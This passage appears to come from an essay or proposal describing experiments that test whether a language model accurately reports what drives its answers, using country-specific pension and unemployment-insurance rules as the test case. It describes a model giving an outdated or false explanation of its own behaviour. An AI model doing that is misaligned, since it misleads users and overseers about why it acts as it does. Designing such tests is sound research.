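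Researchers could then adapt the nonsense-question experiment. After training the model to report its readings, they would train it to use Canadian rules for English-language questions about pensions, without training it on any new reports. They would ask which country it would assume before letting it answer a pension question, so that it couldn't get Canada from its own answer. A model that recites its old default would still say the United States.

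To test whether a model correctly reports what caused its answer, researchers could train another copy to use American rules whenever the term "unemployment insurance" appears, in any language, and to answer generally when it doesn't. If that copy still explains an American answer with "because you wrote in English", it is repeating an explanation that is no longer true.
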